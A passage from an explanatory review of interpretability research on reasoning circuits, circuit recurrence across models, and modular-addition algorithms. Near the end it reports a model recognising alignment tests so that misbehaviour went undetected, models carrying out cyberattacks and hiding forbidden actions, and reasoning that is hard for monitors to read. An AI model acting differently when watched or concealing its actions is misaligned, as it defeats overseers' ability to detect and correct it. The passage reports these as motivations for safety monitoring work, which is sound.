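The researchers suggest that these extra heads help explain the larger model's accuracy, which was 86% on a mixture of "and" and "or" problems. But they studied the smaller models only on "or" problems, where a model can ignore the word "or" and name a true variable from the right rule. The circuits in the two smaller models are therefore evidence that they find the right rule, but not that they apply "or". The 27B model may have operator heads because it is larger, or because only it was tested on problems that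 require them. The researchers also analyzed the 27B model less thoroughly because they had limited computing power.

They also trained a three-layer transformer on these problems alone, and it answered every test problem correctly without the four-step circuit, using a less orderly method. When the question concerned the simpler rule, the answer was already readable after the second layer. The third layer used a single direction in the activations to determine which kind of rule the question concerned. Subtracting this direction made the model begin its proof with the right token for the other rule.

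### From tokens to variables

In the logic problems, the prompt states the rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a different team from the one that built SOCRATES, studied rules that a model has to infer from examples. One of their prompts has three lines of random tokens:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
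- ks ^ ixe ^

The pattern is ABA, so the next token should be "ks". Under the other rule they used, ABB, it would be "ixe". With two complete examples, Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head is of little use here, since "ixe" has not occurred before and there is nothing to copy from an earlier occurrence. Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol-abstraction heads act at the third item of each complete example. They attend to the earlier item with the same token, but copy its position in the example instead of its identity. The second "iac" is now marked as a repeat of the first item, which makes it an A.
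2. In middle layers, symbolic-induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the earlier examples, find A there, and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads look up which token is A in the unfinished example and output "ks".

### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

To test the first two stages, the researchers paired the prompt with one that uses the same tokens under the ABB rule:

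- ilege ^ iac ^ iac
- yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
- ixe ^ ks ^

The correct answer is again "ks", so copying an activation that contains the token "ks" from this prompt to the first should change nothing. If the activation instead contains the variable B, the model should follow the ABB rule on the first prompt and produce "ixe", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. This test is stricter than most of the swaps in earlier sections because a patch cannot succeed by copying the answer itself.

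The patches shifted the prediction towards "ixe" at the third items of the examples in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished line. This patch worked in later layers. When they ablated heads of any one type, beginning with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model.

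They also measured whether the heads' outputs were more alike when the variable was the same or when the token was the same. The table shows the correlation with each pattern.

| Heads | Same variable | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic-induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Scores for symbolic induction correlated strongly with those for function-vector heads (0.86), which encode the task in few-shot prompts, but barely with those for ordinary induction (0.11). Symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be largely the same heads.

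Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples, and all of them had the three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear symbol-abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when Llama-3.1 70B completed letter-string and word analogies. The important heads for letter strings overlapped with those for ABA and ABB, but the heads for word analogies overlapped little, so the model seems to use a similar method with different heads for words.

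In a later study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families as prompts gained examples, and found that the stages already work before the model is accurate. With no examples, the prompt doesn't indicate the rule, and accuracy was 1%. Copying in activations from prompts with more examples raised it to 56%. With one example, the same procedure raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

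### Choosing rules in a written proof

Both of these studies analysed a single prediction. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examined longer proofs that a model writes out step by step. The prompts list 8 to 18 facts and rules about letters. In each step, the model writes down the facts established so far, the premise it will use, the rule's number and the conclusion.

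Most tokens in these proofs are predictable. The models' predictions were uncertain mainly about which premise to use, whether to add a second one, and which rule to apply. The first premise must already be proven, satisfy some rule, and fit the breadth-first search order of the solved examples.

For each choice, the researchers changed the relevant fact, rule or example and patched in activations from the original prompt. Heads that mattered at the changed text count as reading heads, and heads that mattered just before the choice count as decision heads. The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head dominated the choice of rule.

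They then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, first those for the choice of rule alone (about 1% of all heads) and then those for all three choices (about 3%). The table shows how many steps were still correct and how many outputs still had the right format.

| Model | Rule heads removed: correct steps | Valid format | All three groups removed: correct steps | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
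| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 8.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

With no heads removed, Llama got about 50% of the steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. Removing 3% of heads at random did far less damage. The first two columns are better evidence than the headline figure of 3%, because removing 1% was nearly as harmful and left the format intact in all four models. Removing all three groups destroyed the format in Qwen3-4B, so some of those heads probably help with syntax too.

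In one example, Phi-4 still copied some of its new conclusions into its list of known facts after the ablation, but it went through rules 1 to 7 in the order the prompt listed them, whether or not they applied.

On two established sets of logic problems, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, the full ablation reduced accuracy to about chance or below. Some of these scores don't measure reasoning. Llama, for example, scored zero on ProntoQA because it repeated itself until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. The ablation also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than removing random heads did, so the ablated heads are not used only for logic.

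### A rule or a template

Kim, Valentino and Freitas, in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, describe the dispute as between systematic principles of inference and superficial patterns from the training data. They found a circuit for syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", that suppresses the middle term, B. The dispute is hard to settle because either explanation could explain this suppression. Suppressing the middle term is part of drawing the right conclusion, but a model that merely avoided repeated terms would also leave out B, much as GPT-2 small avoids a repeated name.

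The evidence that these circuits apply a rule is that they respond correctly when the content changes. Hong and colleagues varied the letters, the order of the rules, the truth values and, in the largest model, the logical operator, and the relevant heads reacted as the researchers' account predicts. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a memorised sequence of words would not produce "ixe".

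The models may have relied on a template, since the problems hardly varied in form. Every problem in *A Implies B* has two rules and three facts and comes after solved problems with the same structure. Hong and colleagues say that they still need to test longer chains of rules. The ABA task can't show whether an item's position within its example or the variable before it determines where symbolic-induction heads attend. Yang and colleagues therefore used longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, and found that position mattered more. Matching positions lets the heads handle more complicated patterns, but they might well fail if one example contained an extra word.

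In the most direct test of a different format, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the symbolic proofs as English sentences in two ways and searched for the important heads again. In Llama, at least three of the top five heads were the same across formats for all ten roles, and in Qwen3-8B this held for seven of the ten. The overlap was highest for heads that select a premise or a rule and lowest for heads that carry the search order, whose effects were small to begin with. So the evidence is weakest for the most ambitious part of the claim, that the circuits carry out a search algorithm learned from the examples. The English versions also kept the same sequence of steps, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to arbitrary formats.

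The evidence so far indicates that the models apply rules to new content in a format the prompt has made familiar. It is unknown whether the same heads would apply the rules outside that format.

### How symbolic the circuits are

Yang and colleagues call a mechanism symbolic if its variables have the same representation whatever their values and work as pointers, which the model can use to look up values stored elsewhere. The retrieval heads are good evidence that the variables work as pointers, since they attend to the first item of the unfinished example under ABA and to the second under ABB.

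The first property holds only in part. A decoder trained on one set of tokens distinguished ABA from ABB on entirely new tokens more than 98% of the time, so the heads' outputs contain some information that is independent of the tokens. But the outputs also retain traces of the tokens, and decoding doesn't show that the model uses the independent part. Better evidence comes from a second version of Wessel's abstract, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which adds that patches at the induction stage work even between prompts with no tokens in common. The other version's title has "symbolic" instead of "compositional".

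The term "symbolic" is less informative if very simple models qualify for it. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) applies it to a two-layer model trained only to continue abstract templates. In the ABA task, "the variable A" and "the first token in the example" refer to the same token, so a sceptic can describe the whole circuit as copying from a numbered slot. A defender can answer that computers handle variables in much the same way.

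In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues said that the model probably only approximates the three stages. They suggested that the leftover token information might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

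## Whether circuits recur across prompts, tasks and networks

When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote symbolic proofs in English, Llama still used mostly the same attention heads. This is one of several kinds of recurrence that people often conflate, though a circuit can show one without the others. The circuit behind the Dallas question might work for other cities, or its parts might serve questions about other subjects. Another network might go from city to state to capital in the same order, whether or not its heads and neurons match the original's.

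| Question | Result that would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the circuit hold on other prompts of the same task? | Mostly the same components matter on each prompt, and ablating them hurts performance on prompts that the search did not use |
| Do its parts serve other tasks? | A component does the same job in a second task, and removing it harms those two tasks more than unrelated ones |
| Does another network use the same algorithm? | The same intermediate results appear in the same order, and swapping them changes the answer in the same way |
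| Do matching components carry out the algorithm? | Researchers can pair the heads or neurons of two networks by what they do, and ablating either member of a pair has a similar effect |

### The same task, prompt by prompt

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five open models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's components with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They then measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task circuit covered.

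How much of a circuit recurred across prompts depended almost entirely on the size of the components. The task circuit consists of the components that mattered on at least half of the prompts. It covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which the researchers tried in one model, recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

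Different neurons can play the same role on different prompts, as the Texas and California features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the low figure doesn't show that the model uses a new algorithm for every prompt.

The high figure is also weaker evidence of overlap than it looks, because two prompts can share an MLP layer and use completely different neurons within it. These models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, compared with more than 200,000 neurons.

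Li and Subramani repeated the search with a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in the usual estimate with a different backward signal. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

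### Parts that serve many tasks

Early work suggested that circuits recur across networks and tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small again in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They also found that this circuit and the circuit for another task, in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one, have 78% of their attention heads in common.

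They also adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the indirect-object circuit. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the 78% overlap in heads, since two tasks can share heads simply because every task needs them.

Li and Subramani tested that possibility. They measured how much accuracy each task lost when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss on that task when they ablated the circuits of the other five. A difference near zero means a task's own circuit is no more important to it than the other tasks' circuits are on average.

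| Circuit made of | Extra damage, EAP-IG | Extra damage, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur across prompts but are hardly specific to their task, and circuits of neurons are the reverse.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the six task circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP layers, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task. It isn't surprising that a model performs badly at everything without these parts.

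The result is therefore stronger evidence about automatically selected circuits, which can consist almost entirely of MLP layers, than about a hand-traced circuit like Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. Consistent with this, ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged, as expected if attention heads perform most of the task's computation.

Among the larger components, removing only the parts that a task's circuit didn't share with another task's circuit generally hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. When Li and Subramani removed the unshared parts of its circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average.

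Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading, that models generalise through reuse. A model that has learned to retrieve an item from its context would benefit from applying that ability everywhere. But reuse also means that editing a whole MLP weight matrix to change one behaviour is likely to disturb others, as happened when He and colleagues copied a fact into six layers.

### The same sum in digits and in words

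Arithmetic allows a more precise test of reuse because researchers can change a problem's wording without changing the calculation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models 2,000 problems such as "44 + 22 =". They also posed the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model answered 87.4% correctly in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

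To find the neurons a model used, the researchers compared each problem with a version with the opposite sign, such as 44 − 22. They estimated how much each neuron pushed the model towards its answer to the first problem and away from its answer to the second. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because a search based on correct answers would have found neurons that *could* solve the problem, which matter little when the model usually fails. For each format, they averaged the estimates over the problems and took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit.

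Of the three languages, English had the circuit that shared the most neurons with the circuit for digits. The Jaccard index was 0.145 for English (roughly 25% of neurons shared), 0.078 for Spanish (roughly 14%) and 0.069 for Italian (roughly 13%). Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their neurons.

Models with more overlap also tended to do better on problems written in words. The correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian result isn't statistically significant with only 13 models.

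Comparing individual problems within one model is more informative than a correlation across models, which might only show that better models have tidier circuits. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied on the digit circuit significantly more for problems they solved than for those they failed. A model's answer was almost always wrong when it barely used that circuit, but could still be wrong for some other reason when it did use it.

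Reliance on the circuit is a useful predictor of correctness, but not an unusually strong one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). In Spanish, it accounted for 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues also say they know which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

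These results can be consistent with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons rarely recur, because the two studies count neurons differently. A neuron that is in the top group on fewer than half of 2,000 problems can still have a large enough average effect across them for De Varda and colleagues to count it, even though Li and Subramani would not.

### The same algorithm through training

Researchers find most circuits in finished models, which companies may then train further. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined whether circuits survive further training. They followed the circuits for several simple tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers trained these open models on the same data and saved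 them at many points during training.

The abilities, and the types of head behind them, appeared after similar amounts of training at every model size. Later in training, one head might stop performing its function and another take over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same algorithms and types of head recurred in models of different sizes, although larger models tended to have larger circuits.

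So a list of the heads in a circuit may be out of date after more training, but the description of what they do together may still be right. Li and Subramani's findings complicate this a little, because consistency between prompts in OLMo 2 1B was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. A model can keep its general method while using a more varied set of components to carry it out.

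### Different architectures, different emphasis

The Pythia models differ mainly in size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared three models with about a billion active parameters that differ in more ways. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B resembles OLMo but sends each token through only 8 of the 64 blocks of neurons in each layer, a design known as a mixture of experts.

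The study sorted heads into types by where they attend, ablated each type, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. On the indirect-object task, accuracy before ablation was 90.4% in Pythia, 87.8% in OLMo and 58.6% in OLMoE. The table shows the change in accuracy after ablation, in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
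| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Pythia can't do the task without its previous-token heads, while the other two do better without theirs. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads act through induction heads. But removing induction heads lowered Pythia's score by only one point, so Pythia must use the information from its previous-token heads in some other way.

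The study also covered making greater-than comparisons, continuing an ordered sequence such as the days of the week, and remembering which of two people lives in which city. It concludes that no two of its twelve task-model combinations match in both the main type of head and the size of its effect.

That conclusion is too strong for these results. In the city task, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered the models' scores by 32 and 38 points, respectively. In the indirect-object task, the models are also more alike than their accuracy suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE did not change its accuracy but cut the lead of the correct name from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore steer all three models away from the repeated name, but removing them changes the top answer in only some of the models.

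The study's measurements also warrant caution. It reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts and treats the task as too hard for a model of that size, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. The two set-ups must differ in some way that matters, and the study doesn't explain the gap.

How much this contradicts the Pythia results depends on what each team varied. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied many checkpoints and several sizes of one model family, all with the same design and training text. The later study compared three designs but used only one fully trained model of each, so it can't separate the effects of design, training data and random starting weights. Its suggestion that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks is based on three tasks in one model.

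The two are compatible if training on similar data tends to produce the same types of head but the division of labour between them can vary. The comparison of logic circuits in two Gemma models and Mistral fits this too, since the same four groups of heads appeared in all three models but were connected differently. Simple vision features such as curve detectors recur more reliably, but they are much closer to the input.

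### Adding numbers by rotation

A network small enough to train in minutes can perfectly learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers can therefore retrain it fifty times to see what changes, which is impractical with a billion-parameter language model. They can also work out the algorithm it learned from the weights.

Nanda and colleagues did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) for a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The network had turned addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle, at the point

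(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk / p

Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence from 0 to p goes around the circle. The network then combines the points for a and b with the standard formulas

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

and gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

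Take 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, with k = 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and five is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give

cos = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which is the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

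With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 on this circle, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of k and adds up the scores. On a circle with k = 40, for example, the neighbours score −0.61.

### Adding numbers by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that solve the same problem differently. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they take the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying.

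For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. On the clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2. So do 0 and 2, and 1 and 1, but the midpoints of those pairs lie at 30 degrees. Since 30 and 210 degrees are opposite directions, every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same straight line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible sums has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle like a pizza. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same for opposite points on a line and are easy for neurons to compute.

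The method has a weakness that rotation lacks. Ten and four also add up to 2, but they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre and lies on all the lines at once. In general, the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b) / 2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

so the network is less sure of its answer the closer the two numbers are to being opposite. For 9 and 5 the first factor is 0.5. Using several circles solves this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one usually aren't on another.

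The formula also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart, because a network is averaging if its confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the main examples, a transformer with ordinary attention learned to rotate, and one whose attention was fixed to weigh both numbers equally learned to average. Small differences in the settings or starting weights could also change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran both in parallel.

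Both kinds of network give the right answer to every sum. Someone who analysed only one kind could reasonably have concluded that the method they found is how transformers do modular addition.

### What recurs when training is repeated

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeatedly trained networks on modular addition and related problems, such as combining two successive reorderings of a set of objects. They described an algorithm that covers all of these problems by representing each element as a matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are the rotations described above.

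They found this algorithm in every network, but the matrices each network used, their number, and the order in which it learned them varied from run to run. For modular addition, one run might settle on circles with k = 14, 35 and 41 and another on 5, 22 and 47. A researcher who understood the first network would know what to look for in the second and could list all the circles it might contain, but couldn't predict which ones it did. They also couldn't match the two networks neuron by neuron, because neurons that work with different circles respond to different sums.

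Even here, people disagree about what the algorithm is. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings of five objects and described a different method, based on smaller groups of reorderings within the full set. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that rotation and averaging are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do. This problem is closely related to the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues raised for single networks.

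### Five respects in which circuits can match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 9.6 copies names" can't be a claim about models in general. He proposes that researchers state in which respect they expect two circuits to correspond:

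- function, meaning that components in both models do the same job
- position, such as a similar relative depth
- development, meaning that they form at a similar stage of training
- relations to other components, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head
- configuration, meaning that they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Induction heads do well on the first four, which may be why they became the standard example of universality. They also perform an operation on tokens that directly helps predict text. Trott suggests that mechanisms of this kind are more likely to recur than mechanisms that researchers define using human concepts.

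He tried the scheme on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size from different starting weights. The heads formed at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the preceding token during training. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and became more selective.

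The position of these heads was much less regular than the time in training when they appeared. In the 14-million-parameter model, for instance, they tended to form in one of two layers, depending on the run.

The study's design partly explains the agreement in timing. All the models belong to one family and learned from the same data, and any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will look alike. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model relies on them. But he deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings don't carry over between runs of the same model, they are unlikely to carry over in harder cases.

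The proposal is more a vocabulary than a theory so far, since it doesn't predict which models will share a circuit. Trott says progress would mean classifying models in a way that predicts this. He argues that people would still need terms to describe what automatic methods find, even if those methods can soon search every new model from scratch.

The evidence for recurrence is thinner for individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different starting weights. They counted a neuron as universal if its activations over five million tokens matched those of some neuron in another copy much better than expected by chance. Three-quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons were universal. Most neurons that were universal early in training remained so later.

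Nandan and colleagues report that ablating these few shared neurons changed the models' predictions far more than ablating all the others. It would be remarkable if a model could lose some 94% of its neurons with little effect, and this is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that Gemma 3 models need at least a fifth of their neurons on each token. Even if the shared neurons are that important, neurons that fire together don't necessarily belong to the same circuit, and the study didn't examine the connections between them.

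### How much of a large model anyone has traced

These findings concern a small number of circuits. Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models, but any such percentage depends on what one counts. For example, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%, but it explains what those heads do for only one type of sentence, and most of them presumably have other uses.

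The problem is worse for larger models because they have more parts and people use them for longer tasks. An attribution graph explains one token. Explaining 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take 2,000 graphs, and someone would have to work out how they fit together. Researchers chose nearly all the tasks in this section because they end in a single word or number, which is easy to measure.

### Why Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete explanations

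In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team includes Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who helped develop several of the methods in earlier sections. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its own and others' progress toward this goal had been disappointing, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach".

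Most of the team's reasons are familiar: the errors of sparse autoencoders and similar tools, networks that compensate for ablations, superposition, and the drawbacks of networks designed to be readable. The team adds that models now produce long outputs, with random choices at every token and calls to outside tools, so the algorithm to be explained is far more complicated than one forward pass.

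The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regrets how it measured progress. It tracked how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it expected classifiers built on their features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It now recommends choosing a concrete task first and trying the simplest methods before anything elaborate.

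Its main example, a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, involves no circuit. The measured rate was 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The researchers corrected the test while understanding very little about how the model recognised it.

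Google DeepMind regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and doesn't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop. The team thinks very capable AI may be only a few years away, and argues that, given this, an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. Someone who expects more time, or who wants to understand networks for their own sake, could accept all the evidence and still choose to work on reverse-engineering.

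### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team, which produced the Dallas study, had mainly been working towards a full account of neural networks' mechanisms. He wrote that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

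His reasons are more about new demands than the failure of old methods. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model was considering at the time.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of the intermediate steps internally, people who read only the output will miss more of them.

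The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. This requires much less than a complete circuit, since a monitor may only have to detect that a concept is present, as the J-lens does. But the same internal signal must still mean the same thing on prompts nobody has examined, and a monitor built for one model may need rebuilding for the next.
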